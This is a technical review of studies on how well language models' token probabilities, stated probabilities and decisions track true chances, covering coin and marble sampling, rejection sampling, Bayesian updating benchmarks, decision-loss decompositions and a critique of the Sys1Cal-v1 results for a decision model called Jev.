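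Llama's probabilities became less accurate when the text first mentioned an earlier, independent roll of the same die. They shifted toward or away from the number that had come up, although the true probabilities were still 1/6 each. The other models showed similar patterns.

### Asking for the same answer many times

Testers can also sample a model's answers. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to return "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each value of p. With p at 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned "1" in 2 of 100 calls. As p rose, the share of ones stayed near 0 until p reached 0.5, then jumped to nearly 1. Seven other models showed the same jump. The models named in the study include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all from 2025.

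A model that always picks the more likely option (a perfect step) has a mean total variation distance (TV) of 0.25 when the requested probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that ignores the requested probability and flips a fair coin every time would have the same mean TV, so TV alone doesn't distinguish these opposite behaviours.

One possible explanation for the step is a low sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token less random. Temperature changes the token probabilities by the same formula as temperature scaling. Yang and Zhang raised Gemini's temperature from 1 to its maximum of 2, and the step remained. If the two options for the final token had probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, this change would have moved them to about 0.87 and 0.13, and the rarer answer would have appeared more often. Either the probabilities were far more extreme, or text that the model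 generated earlier had already determined the answer.

Preferences for particular words had little effect here. Gemini chose "sun" about 98% of the time when "sun" and "moon" each had a requested probability of 0.50, but it chose "moon" every time when the requested probability of "sun" fell to 0.49. In the marble experiments, however, the order of the colours could outweigh large differences in the number of marbles. The two studies used different models, prompts and readouts, any of which could explain the contrast.

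The pattern was less clear with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the requested probability of "1" at 0.40 and varied that of "2". When the requested probability of "2" was 0.10, "0" should have been the most likely answer at 0.50, but its share ranged from 0% to 100% across five models. So a model doesn't always choose the most likely option, even when the prompt states all the probabilities.

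Asking for several answers in one call does not produce independent samples. With p at 0.49, models typically answered "0" first and then "1", so the second answer tended to balance the first. Over ten answers, the average share of ones was fairly close to p, but the number of ones varied too little from call to call. At p = 0.15, ten independent draws would give exactly one "1" in 35% of calls and three or more in 18%. Most models returned exactly one far more often, while Qwen 3 returned none in about 99% of calls.

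People also find it hard to produce random sequences. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers and three GPT models choose heads or tails 100 times in a game that rewards unpredictability. The share of sequences that passed a statistical test for independence was 98% for computer-generated sequences, 43% for GPT-3.5, 19% for GPT-4o and 7% for the volunteers.

### Using the model to accept or reject a draw

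In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tried to get better samples from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-nano, the newest of which dates from April 2025. They first asked each model directly for a 0 or a 1, collecting 100 answers at each of 101 requested probabilities. The mean total variation distance (TV) was 0.20 to 0.21 for every model, averaged over four phrasings.

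Rephrasing the prompt reduced some models' errors, but the best phrasing differed between models. Llama's error fell from 0.25 to 0.12 when the prompt gave the probabilities of both numbers instead of only the probability of 1. Asking for a longer written explanation before the answer made no consistent difference.

The alternative they propose, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical method. Suppose the target is a 1 with probability 0.30.

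1. An ordinary program draws a 0 or a 1 with equal probability.
2. A prompt describes the target and the program's equal chances, and gives the number drawn.
3. The model decides whether to accept the number.
4. If the model rejects it, the program draws again.

The correct probability of accepting a number x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x))

where P is the target distribution, Q is the program's distribution, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M = 0.70/0.50 = 1.4. The model should therefore accept every 0, and accept a 1 with probability 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Out of 1,000 draws, it would accept all 500 zeros and about 214 of the 500 ones. Ones would make up 214 of the 714 accepted numbers, which is 30%.

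The model still has to make a random choice, which it does badly, but only for one of the two numbers. It should always accept the other, and the models handled such certain cases well. Errors in the random choice also shrink in the result. If the model accepts a 1 with probability 0.23 instead of 0.43, the share of ones falls from 0.30 to 0.19, so an error of 0.20 in the acceptance probability becomes an error of 0.11 in the share.

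Xiao and colleagues derive a general limit. If the acceptance probability for the uncertain number is wrong by at most c, then

TV ≤ Q·M·c / (1 − Q·M·c)

where Q is the program's probability of drawing that number. In the example, Q·M is 0.7, and an error of 0.20 gives a limit of 0.16. They also show that the method beats direct sampling with the same error c whenever c is below 1/(Q·M) − 1, which is 0.43 here.

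For Llama, the mean TV fell from 0.196 to 0.060. With only 100 answers per probability, even a perfect sampler would show an error of about 0.03 by chance, so roughly half of the remaining error could be noise. The other three models improved too, and most of the scores fell by more than half.

Part of the gain came from the prompt. When the researchers presented the number 1 every time and treated acceptance as the answer, Llama's error was 0.117, well below its error in direct sampling. In its explanations, Llama often left M out of the calculation. Telling it to include M nonetheless raised the error in this reduced version to 0.183. The same instruction raised the error in the full method only slightly, from 0.060 to 0.073. The program's draws therefore seem to account for much of the full method's accuracy.

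They would help even a model whose decisions followed a perfect step, rejecting every 1 if the correct acceptance probability were below 0.5 and accepting every 1 if it were above. For a target of 0.45, the model would accept everything, so ones would make up half the results instead of none. For a target of 0.30, it would reject every 1, so its results would not improve. Averaged over all targets, the error would fall from 0.25 to about 0.14.

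A developer who already knows the target probability can make the draw with a random-number generator instead of the model. Yang and Zhang report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right distribution when a user explicitly asked them to generate the answers with code. They add that in a more complex task, a model may fail to use code for a random choice when it should.

### Correct calculations followed by unsuitable answers

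A model that always answers "heads" may still be able to calculate the chance of heads. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek about their random choices in conversation, both described the correct distributions. Xiao and colleagues had Llama judge whether sets of 100 zeros and ones came from a stated distribution. It did this well for sets made by a program, and it often judged correctly that sets it had generated itself didn't fit the distribution it had been asked for.

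One of Yang and Zhang's tasks shows the difference within a single response. Biologists measure gene activity by matching short fragments of genetic material, called reads, to the genes they came from. In this task, one read fits genes A and B equally well, while 1,000 other reads fit only A and 1,500 fit only B. The model must assign the ambiguous read so that the final totals stay as close as possible to the genes' true activity. All five models correctly worked out that they should choose A with probability 0.40, then nearly always chose B. If 1,000 ambiguous reads were all assigned to B, the totals would be 1,000 for A and 2,500 for B, and A's share would drop from 40% to 29%.

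Mondal and colleagues compare the two abilities systematically by turning each scenario into a multiple-choice question about a probability and an unfinished text about the outcome. In one scenario, a table gives the rates of three conditions among two groups of hospital workers. For Sam, a worker whose group isn't given, the probabilities work out to 14.6% for burnout, 10.5% for anxiety and 5.4% for depression.

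When asked for the probability that Sam has anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 0.9996. But when it had to continue a text that stopped just before naming Sam's most likely condition, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 0.99, although burnout is more likely. It then calculated all three rates correctly and still concluded that anxiety had the highest.

The ten models showed similar gaps in other scenarios. When completing an unfinished text about two or four fair coins, most of them ranked the most likely number of heads first. They did this far less often when the text also mentioned an earlier set of flips, but most still answered the multiple-choice version correctly.

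### Should token probabilities match the chances?

Lovering and colleagues assume that when a prompt fixes the chances of several outcomes, a model should give the matching words probabilities in the same proportions. A single answer can't reveal a violation, because if the prompt describes a draw from a bag with two colours, either colour could come out. The harm appears over many answers, as in their example of a model that recommends the same restaurant to everybody in a city with hundreds of equally good ones.

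In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue against reading token probabilities as the chances of events. They distinguish three tasks that call for different probabilities.

- **Continuing a text.** The ideal probability of "heads" is the frequency with which people write that word in such a text. It may not be 0.60, because people don't report everything they see. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models leaned toward calling bananas green, presumably because writers rarely bother to mention that a banana is yellow.
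- **Guessing the outcome.** The best policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time. A model that answered "heads" with probability 0.60 would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.
- **Reporting the chance.** The correct answer is "60%", and the model can put all its weight on that answer without misrepresenting the coin.

Training pushes models from the first task toward the second. Base models learn by minimising log loss, which is lowest when their probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Later training often rewards individual answers. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that answers "heads" with probability q earns on average

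0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest at q = 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, so training does not push q all the way to 1. Wagner and Abend conclude that calling the resulting gap a calibration failure is a category error.

Their account fits much of the evidence. It explains why entropy falls after instruction tuning, why GPT-4o gave red 0.997 and why the answers in *Failure to Mix* form a step. But favouring the wrong option is an error whichever side is right about token probabilities. GPT-4o-mini preferred purple when white was more numerous, and Llama chose anxiety over burnout. Both preferences make the models' guesses less accurate.

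### Two requests about the same coin

Suppose a user tells a model that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and asks, "Which outcome is likelier?" The correct answer is always "heads", so the model should give that word a probability of 1. If it gave "heads" 0.60 and "tails" 0.40, it would answer wrongly in 40% of conversations. Wagner and Abend are clearly right that, in this case, the probabilities of the two words should not match the coin's chances. The rule Lovering and colleagues propose works here only if the tester applies it to the chance that each word is the correct answer, rather than to the chance of each outcome.

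Now suppose the user says, "Flip a coin for me," about the same coin. The user wants a random draw, not a guess about a hidden outcome, so no answer is more accurate than another. Over many conversations, 60% of the answers should be "heads", rather than all of them. If the model replies with one word and the software samples at a temperature of 1, the model should therefore give "heads" a probability of 0.60. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so even a model with perfect token probabilities would return "heads" every time.

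Wagner and Abend suggest that in such cases a model could report the policy, "heads with probability 0.60", instead of sampling an answer from it. That would work well for a program that can make the draw itself, but it would not give the user the result of a coin flip.

Most of the failed requests in these experiments resemble the second one. *Certain but not Probable?* asks models to flip a coin, *Failure to Mix* asks for a "1" with a stated probability, and the instruction-tuned models in the marble experiments were told to match the numbers in the prompt. The argument about accurate guessing therefore doesn't make these failures successes. But the failures are weak evidence about whether the models could have reported the right chance, and several of the same models calculated it correctly.

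For software that needs option probabilities, the choice of readout matters more than who is right about the norm. A program that reads GPT-4o's token probabilities as chances receives 0.997 for red on a nearly even draw, and acts on it if its threshold is 0.95. Typed outputs are one alternative. Wagner and Abend prefer to have the model state the probability in its answer. They accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, but expect training to improve them, since reporting a chance correctly is also the most accurate answer.

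## Probabilities that a model must work out from evidence

In many uses nobody tells the model the chances. It receives data or earlier cases and has to form the probability itself. Suppose a model sees the colours of 50 marbles drawn from a bag, each put back before the next draw, and 35 of them are blue. The probability that the next marble is blue is about 0.70. A model can get this wrong in three ways:

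- Misreading: it counts 29 blue marbles instead of 35.
- Misweighing: it counts 35 but concludes that the probability is 0.95.
- Misreporting: it returns 0.70 but makes decisions that only fit 0.95, or the reverse.

A single returned number can't show which of these happened, but some tests can because they change only one step of the task.

### Counting the evidence

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, tested six language models, the newest from April 2025. Each prompt lists how often every combination of a few variables' values occurred in a set of draws. In one example, the variable X has the value A in 30 of 60 draws. Among those 30, the variable Z is E in 15, F in 9 and G in 6, so the distribution of Z given A is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). To calculate this, a model has to find the six of twelve rows where X is A, add the two counts for each value of Z and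 divide each sum by 30. The exact probabilities are proportions of the listed draws, so they don't depend on assumptions about where the draws came from.

When the question asked for the probability of every listed combination, the mean total variation distance (TV) was at most 0.02. Questions about one variable given another were harder, as the table shows.

| Mean TV, conditional questions | 12 combinations | 54 combinations | 54, with a solved example |
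|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 | 0.198 | 0.082 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.077 | 0.177 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

The solved example was a smaller problem of the same kind, worked through step by step. It removed most of the error in the larger models, which suggests they could do the arithmetic but didn't reliably choose the right steps.

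Pournemat and colleagues then replaced the totals with the raw draws and asked for the most common combination. With 54 combinations and 270 draws, GPT-4.1-mini was right 28% of the time, compared with 96% when it had the totals and 97% when it had the raw draws and a tool for running code. The evidence and the question were the same in all three versions, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from counting.

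The labels used for the outcomes also affected accuracy. The smallest model in a follow-up test, Qwen 2.5 7B, became much less accurate when the outcomes had certain kinds of names, such as fruits or US states, instead of letters. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly changed.

Newer models count better. Sun and colleagues also asked models to make decisions based on the tables of labelled cases in their prompts. With tables of 50 or 100 rows, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made the best decision every time. Many of the true probabilities were within 0.02 of a decision threshold, so its counts must have been nearly right.

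### Updating on coin flips and film ratings

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's probabilities change as evidence arrives over a conversation. The researchers tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one per message, and repeatedly predicts the next flip. The researchers read the probability of heads from the model's token probabilities for the answer letters. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for one letter.

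The exact answer assumes that every bias was equally likely before the first flip:

P(next flip is heads) = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, this gives 76/102, or 0.745. All the models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1.

Neither result is clear evidence of misweighing. The formula assumes that all biases are equally likely, but the prompt only describes the bias as unknown. After three heads in three flips the formula gives 0.80, but a reader who expects most coins to be nearly fair could reasonably stay close to 0.5. That expectation should matter less as the flips accumulate. If it carried as much weight as 20 earlier flips, half of them heads, the reader's answer after 75 heads in 100 flips would be 85/120, or 0.71.

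The larger models may overshoot because "Predict the next flip" asks for a guess. Wagner and Abend's argument would then apply here, since a model could judge the coin's bias correctly and still put nearly all its probability on one answer. Asking the same models to state the bias would help settle this, but the coin test includes only the prediction.

When Samanta and colleagues put all the flips into one prompt instead, the smaller models sometimes gave visibly different probabilities, even though the evidence was the same.

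Their second task has two steps. A model reads descriptions of four types of film viewer, then sees 50 ratings from a new viewer. It has to give the probability that the viewer belongs to each type and a distribution over the viewer's rating of another film. Anonymous labels replace the film titles, so knowledge of films doesn't help.

| Mean TV from the exact answer | Viewer's type | Next rating |
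|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type and worse at giving the distribution of the next rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer something about a user without reliably applying it. To test this, they told each model which type it had ranked first and asked for the rating again. The average predicted rating became more accurate for some models, but the gains were modest and uneven.

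Guessing could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose the true distribution over one to five stars is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). A model that ignores the evidence and gives each rating 0.2 has a TV of 0.20, while a model that puts everything on three stars, the most likely rating, has a TV of 0.60. A larger model that puts everything on the most likely rating would therefore score worse than a small one that ignores the evidence.

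The exact answers in this task are also calculated from more information than the models received. The prompt gives only each type's average rating for a film, while the calculation uses the full distribution of ratings. An average of three stars could mean that everybody gave three or that half gave one and half gave five, so even a perfect reasoner would have a TV above zero.

### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

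To check whether a model misreports its probabilities, a tester needs a second measure of the probability the model is using. Sun and colleagues get one from the model's decisions. In one conversation, the model reads the table of labelled cases and states the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. In separate conversations, it reads the same table and decides whether to label the case positive, given the penalty for each kind of mistake. They use nine pairs of penalties, for which the correct probability thresholds for a positive label are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

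They then compare three actions: the best one under the true probability, the one the stated probability calls for, and the one the model chose. With all expected costs calculated from the true probability, the total loss splits into two parts:

- belief loss = cost of the action the stated probability calls for − cost of the best action
- residual = cost of the chosen action − cost of the action the stated probability calls for

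Suppose the true probability is 0.70, and the penalty is 8 for a false positive and 2 for a false negative, so the threshold for a positive label is 0.80. The expected penalty is 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 for a positive label and 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 for a negative one. If the model states 0.85, which is above the threshold, the belief loss is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0. If it states 0.85 but chooses the negative label, the residual is −1.0 and the total loss is zero. A model that states 0.70 and chooses the positive label has no belief loss and a residual of 1.0.

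The table shows averages over 49 true probabilities and nine thresholds, for cases with five features and 300 labelled rows. Each loss is a fraction of the largest possible loss for that pair of costs. The last column shows belief loss recalculated under the alternative reading of the data, which counts only rows with exactly the same features as evidence.

| Model and reasoning setting | Total loss | Belief loss | Residual | Belief loss, exact matches |
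|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.054 |

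More reasoning removed most of the residual in the three models that appear twice in the table. It did not help Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose residuals rose from 0.004 without reasoning to 0.010 and 0.007 with it, respectively. The belief losses of GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite doubled with more reasoning, but their stated probabilities improved when measured against exact matches (last column). With more reasoning, these models probably relied on the rows that exactly matched the new case. Measured the same way, even the total loss of GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning falls to about zero. When the prompt does not specify the rule, a tester can therefore mistake a different assumption for misweighing.

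The residual may arise either because the model based its decision on a different probability from the one it stated, or because it failed to work out which action followed from its probability. Sun and colleagues separated these causes for GPT-5.5 by removing the table and giving the model only the probability it had stated earlier.

| Share of decisions that fit the stated probability | Decision from the table alone | Decision from the stated probability alone |
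|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 87.0% | 87.7% |

With medium reasoning, the few mismatches disappeared once the prompt supplied the number, so the model must have been using a slightly different number before. It read 300 rows afresh in each conversation, so it may have reached two different estimates without concealing anything. Without reasoning, supplying the number hardly helped, so the model's main difficulty was probably applying the costs. However, the researchers add that the model may not have fully adopted the number it was given.

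A model that labels a case positive at a threshold of 0.6 should also do so at every lower threshold. Otherwise, no single probability fits its decisions. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always followed this rule. Qwen 3.6's nine decisions per case followed it in 71% of the simplest cases and 45% of those with five features.

### Training better probabilities and decisions

Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce both kinds of loss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on their tables of cases, hail forecasts from weather descriptions, and diagnoses from simulated clinical notes. The true probabilities for hail come from an expert-designed model of linked weather events. The true probabilities for the diagnoses come from structured patient records, but the language model reads a note based on the record, so these probabilities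 are exact only if the note gives the same information.

The table shows the changes for hail. Negative numbers are improvements.

| What the training rewarded | Belief loss | Total loss, decision in a separate conversation | Total loss, decision after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each of these on half the examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
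| A probability, then a decision that fits it | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities alone made the model's stated probabilities much more accurate, but the model barely used them in its decisions unless they were already in the conversation. Training on decisions alone produced the best separate decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as bad as before. The model seems to have learned which warnings to issue without learning to report the chance of hail. Good decisions in training would therefore be poor evidence that the option probabilities read by software are accurate.

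Splitting the examples between the two goals was the most dependable remedy. It also worked on the clinical notes, where the total loss fell by 0.153 for separate decisions and by 0.089 for decisions after a stated probability. The gains on the tables of cases were smaller, 0.042 in both formats. In another experiment on those tables, the improvements extended to thresholds not used in training.

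The other trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave less consistent results. Rewarding decisions that fit a stated probability increased its total loss on the hail task by 0.034, even when it made decisions in the same format as in training. Both models are small, and each version was trained and tested on the same kind of task, so the experiments don't show whether a model would learn to form better probabilities in general.

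### Comparisons that separate the errors

A tester can find the source of an error by asking about the same case in two versions and looking for a difference.

| Versions to compare | What a difference reveals | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations; correct totals | Misreading | Pournemat and colleagues |
| Ratings only; ratings and the inferred type of viewer | Misweighing, because the model had not used what it had inferred | Samanta and colleagues |
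| Decision from the data; decision from the model's stated probability | Misreporting, because the decision had relied on a different number | Sun and colleagues |

None of the three studies makes all these comparisons. A fuller test would also compare a model's answers based on correct totals with its answers to a prompt that states the probability. Suppose a model returns 0.95 for blue when 35 of 50 marbles are blue. If it returns 0.70 when the prompt states that the probability is 0.70, it can report the number, and the error is in how it weighs the evidence. If it still returns 0.95, it may be weighing the evidence correctly but reporting the probability wrongly.

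### Learning a hidden rule from labelled memos

ProbabilityBench measures all these errors together. Dai and colleagues give models labelled memos but withhold the rule behind the outcomes. They compared eight decision models with eight language models. Every model saw 25 labelled memos before each new case and answered 900 cases per world, 300 for each of three random seeds. The cases came from the middle difficulty setting, and the score was the mean KL divergence from the true probabilities.

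Language models had the lowest KL in all three worlds, with GPT-5.6 Terra lowest in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowest in covert transfer and credit risk. Both cost $2.00 per million input tokens, and output cost $12.00 per million tokens for Terra and $10.00 for Sonnet. Perplexity Decider was the cheapest model in every world, at $0.02 per million input tokens with no charge for output, while Jev cost $0.042. A 5,000-token prompt costs about a cent with Terra or Sonnet, before any charge for their reasoning, and about a fiftieth of a cent with Jev.

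Dai and colleagues summarise the trade-off between price and KL with a frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. Decision models hold 10 of the 14 places on the three frontiers. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the cheapest model is always on the frontier, however bad its probabilities are, so Perplexity Decider's price guarantees its three places.

The models compared also differ in both type and amount of reasoning. Terra and Sonnet used medium reasoning, while four of the other language models had reasoning switched off, so part of the winners' advantage could come from that setting. The researchers do not claim that the differences between neighbouring models on the frontier are statistically significant.

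Only two models, Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna, were tested with more examples, using 500 cases per world for each seed. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 lowered Jev's KL from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Both models started well below the 0.36 that a constant answer would get, so they had some useful knowledge of which papers get accepted, but with 50 examples Luna did worse than the constant answer.

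In the credit risk world, both models improved with examples, Jev more than Luna. In the covert transfer world, Jev hardly changed and Luna did best with no examples.

Luna's mean KL may plausibly have risen in peer review because it misweighed the evidence. The examples show only acceptances and rejections, never probabilities, so a model that finds a rule fitting all 50 may return numbers close to 0 or 1. KL penalises such answers heavily. For example, if the true probability is 0.50 and a model returns 0.02, the KL is 1.27. If one in six answers went from exactly right to an error of this size, the mean would rise by 0.21, the whole increase. Errors on individual papers can't have been much more extreme, since none of Luna's peer-review answers was below 0.001 or above 0.999.

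Luna may also have misread the memos, because 50 of them make a long prompt full of irrelevant details. But length alone can't be the cause, because Luna improved on the credit-risk prompts as they grew longer.

The examples may also have led Luna to replace its initial assumptions with a less accurate rule. With an acceptance rate of 24%, 50 memos contain only about 12 accepted papers, which is little evidence about eight quality factors and three kinds of paper. But Jev improved with the same memos, so they did contain usable information.

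Luna was also the coding agent that recovered the complete rule in one run of the covert-transfer world. That run used the easiest setting, so its success doesn't directly conflict with Luna's poor use of examples at the middle setting. But it shows that Luna can sometimes find a hidden rule when it writes a program to read the memos.

The published averages don't show which of these explanations is right. The same mean KL could come from a few very bad answers or many moderately bad ones, and Luna's response to extra examples varied substantially between the three seeds. A direct test would be to put the rule in the prompt, including the weights, the threshold and the chance of each random adjustment. If Luna's KL then fell close to zero, its problem would be learning the rule from examples. If the KL stayed high, the next test would be to supply the calculated probability as well and check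 whether Luna returned it unchanged.

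## Decision models that return probabilities: the Sys1Cal-v1 results

In September 2026, Porcedda tested Jev on the 365 true-or-false items of Sys1Cal-v1, asking each one ten times as a Noul, a Choice and a Score. The overlaps below are between the average of the ten answers and the true distribution.

The comparison model was SemIf, an open-source program that gives only Choice answers. According to Zhu and colleagues, it takes its option probabilities from the token probabilities of an unmodified language model.

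| Output | Mean overlap | Mean error (TV) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| Jev, Score (expected level) | 0.886 | 0.114 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.764 | 0.236 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.629 | 0.371 |

Jev's error on Sys1Cal-v1 was almost three times as large through Choice as through Noul, for the same statements and evidence. On labelled questions, Deußer and colleagues had measured a lower ECE for Jev's Choice answers (0.028) than for single Nouls (0.052), so a developer who went by ECE would have picked the answer type that did worse on Sys1Cal-v1.

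Averaging the ten answers probably hid little of Jev's error. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used the model to replicate seven political science studies, found that Choice probabilities changed by an average of 0.006 when a request was repeated in the same run and 0.012 when it was repeated about 47 minutes later. *TrialJev* (2026), a study of screening patients for clinical trials, sent 2,638 cases to Jev twice. The largest change was 0.11, and 23 decisions flipped at a threshold of 0.5. Neither study used Sys1Cal-v1, but these changes are small compared with an average error of 0.236.

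### Would a constant answer have done as well?

Porcedda does not report the score of a constant answer or the spread of the true probabilities, so any comparison with a constant answer depends on an assumption. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always returning 0.5 would give an overlap of 0.75. Jev's Choice answers would then beat that score by only 0.014, and SemIf would score far below it.

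SemIf could beat the constant only if the true probabilities were more than 0.371 away from 0.5 on average, which means typical values below 0.13 or above 0.87. The published examples include 0 and 0.105, which are that extreme, but also 0.484 and 0.8, which are not. Jev's Noul answers would lose to the constant only if the true probabilities were within 0.082 of 0.5 on average, which the examples make unlikely.

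The published averages also pool all six families of problems, so they don't show how much of the error comes from items that state the probability outright and how much from items that require Bayes' rule.

### The lean towards "True"

Jev's Choice answers erred towards "True" overall. When the true probability was 0.5 or more, Choice tended to return a very high probability for "True". Below 0.5, its answers were more scattered but still shifted towards "True" overall. The Noul answers and the expected levels from Score stayed closer to the true probabilities.

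Porcedda then plotted the Choice answers against the expected levels from Score, and the points followed a curve. This suggested that a single formula might connect the two.

The proposed explanation is that Jev divides its probability among three values: true (T), false (F) and uncertain (U). Choice has no option for "uncertain", so that share disappears and the other two expand to fill the gap:

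Choice's probability of "True" = T / (T + F) = T / (1 − U)

Porcedda takes T from the expected level in Score, written here as m and scaled to run from 0 to 1. The uncertain share is

U = m^α · (1 − m)^β

and F is whatever remains. The values that best fit Jev's answers are α = 0.530 and β = 1.011. The table shows what the formula gives.

| Expected level m, taken as T | Uncertain share U | Predicted Choice probability of "True" |
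|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The formula accounts for 83% of the variance in the Choice answers (R² = 0.834). Its mean absolute error is 0.110 lower than that of a formula with no uncertain share.

On this curve, Choice's probability of "True" passes 0.5 when m is only about 0.32. If m is close to the true probability, as Porcedda assumes, Choice gives "True" a probability of 0.63 for a statement with a 40% chance of being true. Even a program that uses only the top option would then pick "True", although "False" is more likely.

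### Is there a hidden third value?

Porcedda tested whether the uncertain share is real by multiplying U by a scale factor that would be zero if no such share existed. The best single value for the whole dataset was 0.978. When estimated separately for each of the 92 problems, the factor averaged 0.821 (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. If Score gives an expected level m and Choice returns any c ≥ m, an uncertain share of U = 1 − m/c reproduces c exactly and always fits within the available 1 − m. For example, m = 0.400 and c = 0.632 give U = 0.367. A positive scale factor therefore shows only that Choice tends to give "True" more probability than Score does. A preference for the word "True" would produce the same result, and so would a preference for the second option, since Porcedda's sample item lists "False" first and the paper describes no test with the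 order reversed.

The formula also takes the whole uncertain share from "False". If that share came equally from "True" and "False", an item with m = 0.5 would have a Choice probability of 0.5, but the fitted curve gives 0.76. Porcedda justifies the assumption on the grounds that Noul and Score are already close to the true probability, so T should have nothing missing. But the same reasoning applies to "False", because if m is close to the true probability of "True", then 1 − m is equally close to the true probability of "False".

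Porcedda presents the formula as a description of how the two outputs are related. It does not prove that Jev represents a third value internally. A more direct test would offer "uncertain" as a third option in Choice. For an item with m = 0.40, the explanation predicts about 0.40 for "True", 0.37 for "uncertain" and 0.23 for "False".

### What the correction achieves

A developer can use the formula as a correction by running it backwards, looking for the value of m that would produce the number Choice returned. For a returned 0.632, that value is 0.400:

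1. 0.400^0.530 = 0.615 and 0.600^1.011 = 0.597.
2. Their product gives U = 0.367.
3. 0.400 / (1 − 0.367) = 0.632.

These are the two probabilities in Porcedda's decision problem, where an error costs 100 and a handover costs 45. The correction changes the action with the lowest expected cost from treating the statement as true to treating it as false. If 0.400 is the true probability, the switch lowers the average cost from 60 to 40.

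Porcedda also considers a program that keeps the uncertain share, U. It treats the probability of the statement as lying anywhere from T to T + U, here from 0.400 to 0.767, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. That loss is 60 for treating the statement as true, 76.7 for treating it as false and 45 for handing the case over, so the program hands it over. If the true probability is 0.400, the expected loss from the handover is 5 higher than from the best action.

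| Jev's output | Mean overlap | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Choice as returned | 0.764 | 0.771 |
| Choice after correction | 0.880 | 0.903 |
| Interval from T to T + U | 0.931 | 0.978 |

The paper's abstract highlights a rise in the median score from 0.771 to 0.978 (0.971 in the conclusion). But the higher figure is a score for intervals. An interval gets a perfect score if it contains the true probability, and otherwise loses only the distance from that probability to its nearer end. An interval from 0 to 1, which gives no information, would therefore get a perfect score on every item.

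Porcedda acknowledges that wider intervals are easier to satisfy and reports a mean width of 0.292. An interval of that width fixed at 0.354 to 0.646 would have a mean score of 0.875 on evenly spread true probabilities without using the question. The lower end of Porcedda's interval is the expected level from Score, which has a mean overlap of 0.886 by itself, and extending a single number into an interval can't lower its score.

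The fair comparison is between single numbers. The correction cuts the mean error of Choice from 0.236 to 0.120, but the uncorrected Noul answers have a mean error of 0.082. For a true-or-false statement, a developer would do better to ask for a Noul than to correct a Choice. A correction would be more useful for questions with three or more options, where a single Noul can't replace a Choice, but Porcedda's formula covers only "True" and "False".

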